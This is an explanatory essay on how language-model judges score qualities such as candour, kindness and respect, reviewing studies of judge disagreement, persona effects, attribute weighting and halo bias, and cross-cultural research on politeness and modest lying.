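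A Gemma-based reward model might favour reply B to the weak report, with its praise for effort, more than a Llama-based one would, but the study doesn't show this because it scored answers to very general questions, not whole replies. The researchers note that their earlier searches for high-scoring answers several tokens long found similar patterns. A reward model also receives no rubric. A judge model that does receive one starts from the same kind of base model, but clear instructions could easily outweigh such a mild preference.

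### Companies' priorities and one shared rulebook

OpenAI's Model Spec, like Anthropic's constitution, sets out how the company's models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied what models do when such a document leaves them to choose between two good things.

The researchers started from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's conversations with users. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write requests in which an assistant could not fully serve both values. In one request, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. The researchers also made versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the two values. After filtering, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

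Twelve models answered: five Claude models, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Newer models have since replaced all of them. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0, for a reply that strongly opposes a value, to 6, for one that strongly favours it. The researchers scored every reply on each of the scenario's two values and measured disagreement as the larger of the two standard deviations across models. In a set of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

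To compare the models' priorities, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus name the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others, then sorted these values into 26 categories. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth and critical thinking, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence. Some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others, but these differences did not correspond to which company made the model.

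In one request, a bereaved user asked for a birthday letter written as if by their late father, with his nickname for them and his favourite sayings. Unlike most of the other models, three Claude models offered sympathy but declined to write as the father. Writing the letter and declining could both count as kind, and a model that declines might well give a low score to an assistant that writes it. This is the usual argument for expecting post-training personas to affect verdicts.

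These profiles have two weaknesses as evidence about post-training. First, a company's models share much more than a specification, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences could also come from pretraining data or other alignment data. Second, the profiles partly depend on a judge, because a Claude model identified the values and the initial list came from Claude's conversations.

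The same study had three of the twelve models act as judges. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the full Model Spec, a scenario and a reply from one of OpenAI's models, and labelled the reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Across 5,000 replies, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%.

| Pair of judges | Difference in flag rate | Agreement |
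|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 12.6 points | 67.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6 points | 72.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 point | 76.8% |

Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42, which is moderate. Pairs agreed on 72.2% of replies on average, compared with about 52% expected by chance.

Severity explains only part of the disagreement. If Claude had simply been stricter than o3, it would have flagged everything o3 flagged plus another 12.6% of the replies, and the two would have agreed on 87.4%. They agreed on only 67.5%, so o3 must have flagged about 10% of the replies, or roughly 500, that Claude passed. o3 and Gemini had almost the same flag rate but disagreed on 23% of the replies. Some of this may be random variation between runs, but the researchers read the judges' explanations and concluded that most disagreements came from interpreting the specification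 differently rather than from oversights.

In one case, a parent planning to homeschool asked for a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but would still prepare their children for college. The assistant supplied a detailed outline without either topic and mentioned the value of a well-rounded education. The judge model o3 rated the response compliant because everything in the outline was correct. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because deliberately omitting well-established theories conflicted with the specification's demand for factual accuracy. The specification does not settle whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate, so both judges had to supply their own interpretation. A judge of candour would face the same question if reply B mentioned one of the report's faults and left out the other.

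In another case, an assistant explained a simplified method for assessing loans. This time o3 was the stricter of the same two judges, flagging the answer because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude passed it as educational. No judge was consistently strict or lenient across the cases the researchers examined.

A third case counts against any simple prediction from a company's priorities. A user wanted their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the assistant declined out of respect for the story. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a passage that allows an assistant to push back when a request is against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet found a violation, because the specification lets an assistant transform text that the user provides. One might expect a Claude judge to approve, since Claude models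 often put ethical responsibility first in their own answers. A single case can't refute the idea that priorities shape verdicts, but the study didn't test whether the priorities in a model's own answers predict its verdicts as a judge.

### Whether a persona predicts verdicts

The claim that a judge scores by its post-training persona is therefore mostly an inference. It would gain support if models that behave in a certain way also gave that behaviour higher scores in others, or if changing a judge's persona changed its scores for the same texts. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked at both possibilities, but mostly with tasks other than rating virtue.

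Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a baseline's, and again by how closely their own verdicts matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings correlated at 0.84 on one set of instructions and 0.97 on a harder, more technical set, so models whose answers GPT-4o preferred also tended to judge as it did. Both abilities probably depend on general capability, so we can't infer much from this result about whether a model that writes gently also judges gently.

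In *VALCON*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had each model write some cases that complied with a principle, such as physical safety, and others that violated it. They then cleared the context and had the same model label the cases. Agreement between the intended labels and the later ones ranged from 71% for one Qwen model to 99.8% for GPT-5.1.

A low figure is weak evidence that a model doesn't judge by its own values, because most mismatches seem to come from faulty test cases. In an audit of 200 mismatches, 82% occurred because the model had failed to write the kind of case it was told to write, and only 15% because it reversed its position as a judge. High figures can mislead too. Qwen3-14B agreed with itself 93% of the time, but only about 9% of its cases were violations, and its agreement fell to 68% when the researchers gave compliant and violating cases equal weight. The test also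 assigns the values in advance, so it can't show whether a model that chooses tact over frankness in its own replies would reward the same choice in someone else's.

Judges may also share assumptions with the models they rate. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour. Judge models' ratings tended to match the self-descriptions, but human ratings of the same samples did not. Length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm did not account for this. If a model describes itself as warm and a judge rates it as warm, the two may have learned the same idea of warmth. The result is some evidence that judges apply a standard common to many models, but not that they apply one specific to their own persona.

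Experiments that change the judge's persona give a more direct answer. The simplest ones set the persona in the prompt, and the effect varies widely between judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct. An instruction to be lenient lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 10 points. An instruction to be strict lowered Phi-4-mini's by about 12 points when it reasoned at length, because it began to reject correct answers. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, hardly changed when they answered briefly. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) found that a strict persona could add as much as 20 points to the average error of models grading computer-science exams. After the researchers fine-tuned the graders on about 3,900 human-graded examples, the same prompt had almost no effect. A persona may therefore matter less once a judge has been trained on enough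 examples of the intended standard.

Civelli and colleagues came closer to testing whether values predict verdicts, because they measured the values first. They gave open-weight models thousands of short character descriptions and had them complete a 62-item political questionnaire in each role. The models then had to detect hate speech while playing the roles with the most extreme results. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2.5-32B scored 80.8% without a role and 81.3% with one.

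Differences appeared when the researchers looked at who the hateful posts attacked. The table gives the share of these posts, all labeled hateful in the dataset, that two Llama models flagged as hate speech.

| Judge and target of the post | Left-wing roles | Right-wing roles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, liberals | 66.4% | 47.9% | +18.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | +14.1 points |
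| Llama-3.1-70B, liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | +18.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | −12.8 points |

In the smaller model, a left-wing role raised the flag rate whichever side the post attacked, so the role mostly made the judge stricter. In the larger model, each role was more likely to flag attacks on its own side. This shows that a judge's expressed values can predict which posts it flags as well as how strict it is. But the prompts assigned extreme roles, and a model playing a role may exaggerate that role's opinions. A persona that comes from post-training, without such a prompt, may be much less partisan.

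In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) used activation steering to change the judge without changing its prompt. This method adds a vector to a model's internal activations. To obtain a vector for impoliteness, for example, they averaged the activations for impolite responses and subtracted the average for polite ones. Adding this vector pushes the model towards impoliteness, and subtracting the vector pushes it towards politeness. They did this for seven traits in three open-weight models. Each model then scored the same 4,500 simulated school answers under fixed rubrics, once without steering and once for each direction of each trait.

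Judge models steered towards evil or impoliteness gave lower marks, and those steered towards goodness or optimism gave higher ones. In the two Qwen models, the average mark moved by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, steering away from evil raised the average by 0.233, from a baseline of 0.525. The effect also varied by subject. In Qwen3-4B, the highest and lowest average marks were 0.338 apart for an essay on censorship, compared with 0.021 for a question about cell membranes, where the rubric left little room for interpretation. A judge's persona could therefore affect ratings of kindness more than tests of factual grading suggest.

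Steering almost entirely changed how severely the scorers marked overall. The researchers had used the same steering to produce the simulated answers, so some came from "impolite" or "sycophantic" students, but no steered scorer singled out one type of student for better or worse marks. This suggests that a harsh persona makes a scorer mark more harshly without making it favour students with a similar persona. Steering can also damage a model's reasoning, and in Qwen3-4B it often lowered the quality of written answers in both directions, so some of the changes in marks may reflect a less competent scorer. The rubrics also assessed the content of the answers, not their politeness, so a scorer steered towards politeness might still favour reply B over reply A if the rubric asked about kindness.

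## Whether judges see different qualities or weigh them differently

Two judge models may choose different replies to the weak report because they differ in perception, which is how they compare the replies on a single quality. One may rate reply A as more candid because it names both faults outright, while the other rates the gentle reply B as just as candid. The judges may also differ in prioritisation, which is how much each quality counts towards the verdict. They may agree that A is more candid and B is kinder, but still choose different replies because they give candour and kindness different weight.

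The difference matters to anyone trying to correct a judge, as a small calculation shows. The reading for candour is +1 if the judge finds A more candid and −1 if it finds B more candid, and the reading for kindness works the same way. A's lead, s, is the sum of the two readings, each multiplied by its weight. The Bradley-Terry rule converts s into the probability that the judge picks A.

| | Candour: weight × reading | Kindness: weight × reading | s | Probability of picking A |
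|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1.5 × (+1) | 0.5 × (−1) | 1 | 73% |
| Judge 2 | 0.5 × (+1) | 1.5 × (−1) | −1 | 27% |
| Judge 3 | 1.5 × (−1) | 0.5 × (−1) | −2 | 12% |

Judge 2 reads the replies as judge 1 does but gives kindness the most weight. Judge 3 has the same weights as judge 1 but rates B as the more candid reply, perhaps because B mentions both the tables and the conclusion. If a researcher raises the weight of candour to 3 for judges 2 and 3 to put candour first, judge 2 picks A 82% of the time. Judge 3 picks A only 3% of the time, because its mistake about candour now counts for more. Judge 3 needs a clearer definition of candour or worked examples of blurred criticism.

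### Agreement on qualities, disagreement on winners

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, applied this distinction to 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public datasets. Their 21 judges came from seven model families and ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, but none was a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Each judge picked an overall winner for each pair and, in separate prompts, the reply that had more of each of 87 attributes, such as factual accuracy, verbosity and warmth. The researchers asked every attribute question twice, swapping the order of the replies, and kept an answer only if the judge picked the same reply both times.

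The two smallest judges chose whichever reply came second about 80% of the time, so the main analysis leaves them out. Pairs of the other 19 judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they picked the same winner and 85.9% when they picked different winners. Cao and colleagues call the agreement between judges who picked different winners "hidden consensus". In one case, a user asked for the best home workout, and one reply advised seeing a doctor and a trainer while the other listed exercises. The judges split 8 to 11 over the winner, but all 19 found the list more specific, and all 18 that gave a steady answer found the advice more insightful.

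Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. They agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. But they answered only two or three attribute questions per pair, and the researchers had picked pairs whose differences were easy to inspect.

The 85.9% figure covers only comparisons in which both judges gave a steady answer. When the judges picked different winners, 22% of comparisons met that condition. With one answer per question instead of two, agreement was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on winners, so agreement on attributes was no longer higher. Filtering out unsteady answers removes noise, but it probably also removes the hard cases. The judges often disagreed about whether there was any difference to report. When "no clear difference" counts as an answer, chance-corrected agreement is lower for attributes (0.425)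 than for winners (0.491). The judges therefore share perceptions of clear differences, but not necessarily of less clear ones.

### Recovering a judge's weights

Nobody can read a judge's priorities directly, but its verdicts reveal them if its attribute readings are known. Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each judge's own verdicts:

P(judge picks A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

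Each d is +1 if the judge said A has more of an attribute, −1 if it said B does, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. Each w is that attribute's weight, and b is any general leaning towards A. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, as in the calculation for the weak report. The fitted models predicted about 82% of verdicts.

To see whether the weights were stable, the researchers fitted each judge's weights on separate halves of the data. Reliability ranged from 0.911 to 0.986, where 1 would mean identical results. The mean correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609. Random error could lower that correlation even if all the judges had the same weights, so the researchers simulated this case and got an average correlation of 0.944. This suggests that most of the disagreement comes from real differences in how the judges weigh qualities.

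Differences in perception could still have distorted the weights, so the researchers replaced every judge's readings with the majority reading and fitted the weights again. The correlation between judges was then 0.575, and the predictions were almost as accurate as before. The judges' verdicts still implied different priorities when the analysis used one shared description of the replies.

Cao and colleagues ran a more direct check, without fitted weights. They selected cases in which two judges both gave steady answers on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still picked different winners in 14.5% of these cases. The rate fell to 7.5% when the researchers required 40 shared attributes, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from qualities on which the judges hadn't both given steady answers.

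Perception still matters. When the researchers gave each judge's model the weights of one Qwen judge, accuracy in predicting verdicts fell from 82.2% to 79.9%. Swapping the readings instead lowered it to 73.9%. The two swaps are not equal in size, so the results don't show whether weights or readings matter more. The weights also describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal workings, and when two attributes usually occur together, such as warmth and friendliness, the model may split the weight between them somewhat arbitrarily.

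### Respect, politeness, directness and empathy

The 87 attributes include several that matter for virtue ratings. The table shows how they fared in the data from Cao and colleagues.

| Attribute | Agreement when winners differ | Comparisons that both judges resolved | Average size of weight | Match with reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 89.6% | 5.3% | 1.62 | 66.7% |
| Warmth | 89.5% | 16.3% | 1.41 | 66.1% |
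| Politeness | 88.9% | 14.2% | 0.82 | 63.3% |
| Directness | 83.7% | 29.6% | 0.81 | 59.6% |
| Respectfulness | 72.4% | 12.3% | 0.95 | 73.4% |

The first two columns of figures cover cases in which two of the 19 judges picked different winners. The weights come from all 21 judges and ignore whether a quality helped or hurt a reply. A quality of average importance would have a weight of 1. The last column shows how often, for the median judge, the dataset's label favoured the reply with more of the quality.

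Judges rarely found a clear difference in empathy, which is unsurprising given how many questions were about topics like exercise and arithmetic. When they did find one, they usually agreed about it, and it tended to have a large effect on their judgments. With shared readings, empathy was among the three largest positive weights for five of the 19 judges. Gemma-3-27B gave it more weight than the correctness of the final answer. The newer Gemma-4-31B gave following instructions more weight than correctness, and empathy was not in its top three. Two models from the same developer can therefore have quite different priorities.

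Judges that disagreed about the winner agreed much less about respectfulness than about politeness, though the two might seem close to synonyms. Politeness often shows in particular words, such as "please" or "thank you", while judging respect may require a view of how people ought to treat each other. In the example of the weak report, two judges could agree that reply B is more polite but disagree about whether its vagueness is respectful.

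The last column doesn't show why people or models preferred a reply. More respectful replies matched the reference labels 73.4% of the time, but they may also have been more careful or more accurate.

One pair from the study closely resembles the weak report. A user wanted to tell a business partner tactfully that the user's company would write the first draft of their contract. One reply was a long, cordial letter, and the other was a short, direct email. All seven people found the letter warmer and the email more direct, and every judge that answered consistently agreed. Yet 15 of the 21 judges preferred the letter, while the people favoured the email by 4 to 3. The judges may have given warmth more weight than the people did, but the letter was also more detailed, so this pair alone can't show whether they did.

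### Changing the weights without changing the judge

If a judge assesses the qualities of replies well but weighs them wrongly, a researcher can keep its assessments and replace its weights. Cao and colleagues call this reweighting. They fitted new weights to the reference labels in three quarters of each dataset and tested them on the remaining quarter. The labels recorded human preferences, AI preferences or a benchmark's official answers. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

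One dataset inflated this result. Each of its pairs set a plain, correct reply against an elaborate, heavily formatted wrong one, so the new weights could succeed largely by penalising length and formatting. Without that dataset, the average gain was 3.99 points. On JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, agreement fell by 2.35 points. Reweighting also improves a judge only if the labels reflect the standard the researcher wants. The more verbose reply matched the label 79% of the time in one dataset and only 27% in another.

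With only 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges tested. With all the available labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four, perhaps because it can also change how a judge detects qualities in replies, or make the weight it gives each quality depend on the question.

Most people who want to change a judge's priorities will write a rubric. To test this approach, Cao and colleagues turned the six attributes with the largest weights for each judge and dataset into written criteria. This raised agreement with the labels by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Reweighting the same six attributes did better than the written criteria on three judges, by 1.75 to 2.80 points, and worse on the fourth, by 0.07 points.

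The rubrics had an inconsistent effect on the judges' priorities. The researchers inferred each judge's weights from its new verdicts and compared them with the target weights, on a scale where 100 means a perfect match in direction. For Qwen3.5-27B, the match rose from 51 to 72. For the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 59 to 54, even though the judge agreed with the labels more often.

When a rubric lists criteria such as candour and kindness without weighting them, the judge uses its own weights. Cao and colleagues did not test rubrics that include weights, but a strong judge might follow them, as GPT-6.1-sol followed Pan, Xia and colleagues' explicit rule for trade-offs.

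A researcher can avoid relying on the judge to follow weighting instructions by collecting separate scores for candour and kindness and combining them with a published formula, such as one in which candour counts for 60%. Anyone who dislikes the result can dispute the weights. The formula does not correct errors in the candour scores themselves.

### Traits that judges perceive poorly

There is good reason to doubt the scores themselves for some traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, people and a panel of three judge models rated the same 300 chatbot replies on five traits. The correlation between human and judge ratings of individual replies ranged from 0.60 for guardedness (caution and a readiness to refuse) to 0.14 for deference. A deferential reply keeps to the user's request and offers no independent judgement, so deference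 is close to the opposite of candour.

The judges alone don't explain the low figure for deference. The table gives intraclass correlations, which measure agreement between raters, with 1 being perfect agreement.

| Trait | People and judges | Among people | Among judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
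| Boldness | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Deference | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. For example, the figures for people describe the reliability of averaged ratings, so individual people agreed even less. But both people and judges plainly had trouble agreeing about deference. Even a better judge could not closely match human ratings that are so inconsistent. Improving the description of the trait is more promising, perhaps by adding examples of what does and doesn't count as withholding judgement.

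Judges can also agree because they detect something simpler than the trait the researcher named. The study defined verbosity as unrequested elaboration, such as disclaimers and offers of further help. When averaged over each chatbot's replies, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges were apparently rating length to a large extent, and changing the weight given to verbosity would not correct that.

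Averages over many replies are more trustworthy than single scores. When the study compared chatbots by their average scores, the correlation between people and judges rose to 0.78 for guardedness and 0.38 for deference. A developer could therefore have some confidence in a ranking of chatbots by guardedness while distrusting the score of any one reply. The researcher chose the 300 replies to cover a wide range of judge scores, which tends to raise correlations, so agreement on ordinary replies may be lower.

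Judges do much better when a text makes its social cues explicit. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) wrote short profiles of imaginary people that spelled out traits such as warmth, entitlement and aggression, then asked how likeable and easy to get on with each person seemed. Across 34 models and 12 profiles, the mean rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.95. On six of the profiles, the average ratings from 14 models and from 198 people had a correlation of about 0.98.

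This shows that models and people can perceive the same social qualities and combine them in much the same way. However, the test was easy because the six profiles came from three deliberately distinct groups (attractive, mixed and unattractive), so a rater who recognised only the groups would get most of the order right. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models rated the attractive profiles about half a point higher than people did and the unattractive ones about half a point lower. The clearest disagreement was over a profile with limited emotional warmth and inconsistent availability, which the models rated less favourably than people did. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that these two traits may explain the difference, but they did not vary the traits separately.

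Replies A and B are harder to judge than these profiles because they include no statement that the speaker is warm or frank. The judge has to infer warmth or frankness from the wording, as it does with deference.

### When the rubric asks for only one trait

A judge may mark down reply A for candour because A is cold, even if the rubric asks only for candour and so gives the judge no other quality to weigh against it. Researchers who study human raters call it the halo effect when a general impression, or an opinion about one trait, affects the scores for other traits. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's work in 1920.

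A halo acts as a hidden weight. Suppose that replies A and B deserve 5 and 3 for candour, and that the judge would give them 2 and 5 for warmth. If the judge lets warmth affect candour, its score might be

candour score = deserved candour + h × (warmth − 3)

where h is the strength of the halo. A gets 5 − h and B gets 3 + 2h, so A leads by 2 − 3h. With no halo, A leads by two points. With h at 0.5, the scores are 4.5 and 4, and once h exceeds two thirds, the softer reply wins on candour. If h is 1, A gets a 4 and B a 5.

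The respectfulness figures from Cao and colleagues may reflect such an effect. Across all 21 judges, pairs that picked the same winner agreed about respect 89.3% of the time, while pairs that picked different winners agreed 72.2% of the time. Agreement about politeness dropped much less, from 89.0% to 85.3%. The judges may have rated whichever reply they preferred as more respectful. Or they may have honestly disagreed about respect and picked different winners partly for that reason. The figures can't separate these explanations.

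The best direct measurements of halo come from essay marking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in 12 judges as how far their scores for different traits moved together, beyond what one would expect from good essays being good in several ways. For two groups of essays, the judges can be compared with human raters who used the same scoring scheme. In one group, the median judge's halo was 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. In the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. In neither group did any judge show more halo than the higher of the two human raters. Judge models may therefore be less prone to halo than people, at least when marking essays.

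This is only partly reassuring for ratings of candour. If a judge shares a halo effect with its reference pool, the people whose ratings serve as the standard, comparing the two can't reveal it.

A common precaution is to have the judge score each criterion in a separate prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) made this its main method, partly because of research on halo effects in human raters. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes another problem, which is that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change for the same reply when the other criteria in the prompt change. Separate prompts prevent this, but they don't hide the reply's tone, because a judge given only the candour scale still reads all of reply A, including its lack of thanks.

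A better check is to change the warmth of a reply while keeping its candour and the rubric the same. A researcher could add "Thank you for sending this so promptly" to the start of reply A and keep every word of the criticism. If the candour score rises consistently over many replies, the judge is counting warmth as candour. The rubric could then include an instruction to ignore warmth when scoring candour and an example of a curt reply that earns a 5. Repeating the test would show whether the judge had followed the instruction.

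## How standards of politeness, kindness and candour differ between cultures

Most readers would find reply A warmer with a line of thanks, but they may disagree about how cold it was without one. People in some offices expect a senior colleague to point out faults directly, while people in others would take the same words as an insult. Linguists and psychologists began studying these differences decades before anyone asked a language model to rate kindness.

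### Face and the weight of a criticism

The best-known theory of politeness starts from "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. Brown and Levinson (1978), in *Universals in language usage*, compared polite speech in English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico. They found close parallels between these unrelated languages and argued that the same principles lay behind all three. In their theory, everyone has positive face, which is the wish for others' approval, and negative face, which is the wish to act without interference.

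A face-threatening act goes against one of these wishes. Criticism mainly threatens positive face, and a request mainly threatens negative face. Reply A threatens both, because it finds fault with the junior colleague's work and says the report needs rewriting. Miller and Ott note in *Politeness and Etiquette Modeling* that almost any interaction threatens face a little, since it at least demands the hearer's attention.

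Brown and Levinson estimate the weight of a threat by adding three quantities:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition that culture considers the act to be. The table uses invented values from 1 to 5 for criticism of the weak report.

| Who criticises whom | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
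| A senior colleague, a junior one they know well | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| A senior colleague, a junior one they have just met | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| A junior colleague, a senior one they know well | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| As in the first row, but where finding fault is a grave matter | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

The theory predicts that as the weight rises, speakers will move from plain statements to softened ones, then to hints, and finally to silence. They can soften an act by attending to positive face, for example with praise, or to negative face, for example with hedges. Reply B does both, with praise for the effort and the hedge that the tables "might be worth another look". Reply A, with no change in wording, may be quite acceptable at a weight of 6 and shocking at 10.

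The simple sum gives distance, power and imposition equal weight, but societies may not. In experiments published in the early 1990s, Thomas Holtgraves and Joong-nam Yang found that Americans and South Koreans largely agreed about which ways of making a request were more polite, but the relationship between the two people had a larger effect on how the Koreans worded their requests. If a society gives power double weight, the sum for the senior colleague's criticism in the first row rises only from 6 to 7, while the sum for the junior colleague's rises from 10 to 15. Raters from two societies could therefore agree that reply B is more polite than reply A but disagree about whether reply B is polite enough for a junior colleague to send to a superior.

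Politeness can also serve one kind of face and neglect the other. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, had people and three language models write feedback on performances such as a piano piece. The models used hedging and distancing more than people did, even where people preferred to build rapport. Human evaluators still chose the models' feedback over other people's in 66% of comparisons. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the study tested their writing rather than their judging.

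### Knowing one's place

Critics from Japan and elsewhere have doubted that negative face is universal. Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that Japanese speakers care less about protecting their own territory than about acknowledging their position in relation to others. When they meet someone, they commonly say *yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, roughly "please treat me well". Taken literally, this request burdens a stranger, so it should threaten negative face. Japanese speakers consider it polite because it acknowledges that the speaker depends on the other person.

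Sachiko Ide made a related argument in 1989 about honorifics, word forms that mark respect. A Japanese student who mentions that a professor has read a book should use a respectful form of "read", even if the professor is absent and the remark threatens nobody. Ide called this *wakimae*, or discernment: recognising what the situation requires and speaking accordingly. She contrasted it with volition, in which speakers choose a polite strategy to achieve something. Dimitrova-Galaczi's *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* draws much the same contrast between using politeness strategically and using it to mark social position.

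In a 1986 study, Ide and several colleagues asked Japanese and American students how they would borrow a pen from various people. The Japanese answers fell into two fairly distinct groups, one for people who called for formality and one for people who did not. The American answers varied more gradually. The researchers concluded that speakers of both languages use discernment (following social rules) and volition (choosing a strategy), but in different proportions.

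Defenders of a universal core point out that Brown and Levinson always allowed cultures to differ about what face consists of and which acts threaten it. Atsushi Fukada and Noriko Asato argued in 2004 that leaving out an expected honorific itself threatens a superior's face. On their account, the original formula covers honorifics too, because distance and power can make the weight of the threat high even when the imposition is close to zero. But if every breach of an expected form counts as a threat to face, the theory can no longer predict which forms a community will expect.

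Part of the dispute is about words. Locher (2006), in *Polite behavior*, describes the criticism that the idea of face has an Anglo-Western bias, partly because not every language has a metaphor like "losing face", but she agrees with two other linguists that no communication is "faceless". Dimitrova-Galaczi argues that some of the disagreement would disappear if scholars distinguished politeness as a theoretical construct from politeness in the everyday sense. A rubric for judges uses "respectful" in the everyday sense, so cultural differences affect how it is read even if Brown and Levinson are right about what underlies them. A rubric that defines respect as leaving people free to decide, for instance, omits what Matsumoto and Ide consider central in Japan.

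### Lying about a good deed

The best-documented case of communities judging the same words differently concerns children who deny their own good deeds. In *Chinese and Canadian children's evaluations of lying and truth telling*, Lee, Cameron and colleagues (1997) read short stories to children aged 7, 9 and 11. The sample was 120 Chinese and 108 Canadian children, according to tutor2u's study guide, *Lee et al. (1997)*. In one story, bad weather keeps a class indoors at break, and a child, Alex, tidies the room for the teacher. When the teacher asks who did it, Alex answers, "I did not do it."

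In other stories, the child truthfully takes credit for a good deed, or admits or denies a bad one. The children rated both the deed and the answer on a seven-point scale from three red stars ("very, very good") to three black crosses ("very, very naughty").

Chinese and Canadian children rated the good deeds similarly but differed in how they rated what the characters said about them. Canadian children at every age approved of truthfully taking credit and disapproved of lying out of modesty, though older ones disapproved less. Older Chinese children rated the truthful answer less positively than younger ones did. Chinese children's ratings of the lie were negative at 7, positive on the whole at 9, and strongly positive at 11.

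Both groups approved of children who admitted bad deeds and disapproved of those who lied about them, so the Chinese children were not simply lenient about lying. In the terms used earlier for judge models, the difference between the groups was an interaction with one kind of statement, not a difference in severity.

Later studies extended the result to other ages and places. Fu, Lee and colleagues (2001) found the same contrast among adults. Chinese adults rated the modest denial positively and the truthful answer negatively. Unlike Canadian adults, they didn't classify the denial as a lie. The two groups would therefore score it differently under a rubric that penalises lies, even if both applied the rubric faithfully.

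*Psychological and behavioral stability in a rapid changing society* (Fu and Lee, 2024) reviews almost thirty years of this research. Children in Taiwan showed the same pattern as those in mainland China, although early moral education in Taiwanese schools did not include modesty. The effect also remained stable in mainland China through decades of rapid economic growth. Fu and Lee attribute it to a deep layer of Chinese culture that such changes barely alter. The comparisons are evidence that neither school lessons nor poverty is the main cause, but they can't show which part of the culture is responsible.

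Results from Japan show that cultures can also differ in how they judge telling the truth about a good deed. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of how generosity can damage a person's reputation, describes a comparison of Japanese and American children aged 7 to 11. In both countries, older children approved more than younger ones of people who lied to hide a good deed, but the Japanese children were more likely to disapprove of people who truthfully accepted the praise. A judge trained on American opinion might reward modesty well enough but miss that some readers find an accurate claim of credit offensive.

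Lee or Fu co-wrote the original experiment and most of the follow-ups, so work by other researchers is a valuable check. Ma, Chen and Yik (2026), in *When Honesty Meets Modesty*, tested 97 Chinese children and 49 Chinese adults with stories about a school test. Two pupils each get two of four answers right while their classmates get none. One reports the score truthfully, and the other claims to have got everything wrong. Participants chose which of the two was friendlier, warmer, more sincere and more good-natured.

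Participants usually picked the truth-teller over someone who told a modest lie, with odds of 1.84 to 1, or about 65% for a typical participant. When the lie was a boast, the odds were 14.69 to 1, or about 94%. Modesty therefore weakened the preference for the truth-teller but did not remove it. When asked whom to praise after the modest lie, 51% of the adults chose the truth-teller. Only 37% thought other people would like the truth-teller more, though with so few adults this could be chance. In a second sample of 49 adults, 59% chose the truth-teller on the same question, which also did not differ reliably from an even split.

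Participants who identified the liar as the more modest pupil had about a twentieth of the other participants' odds of calling the truth-teller warmer. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that understanding the modesty convention changes how people evaluate honesty. The halo effect could also explain the result, since people who already liked the liar may have been more willing to call that pupil modest.

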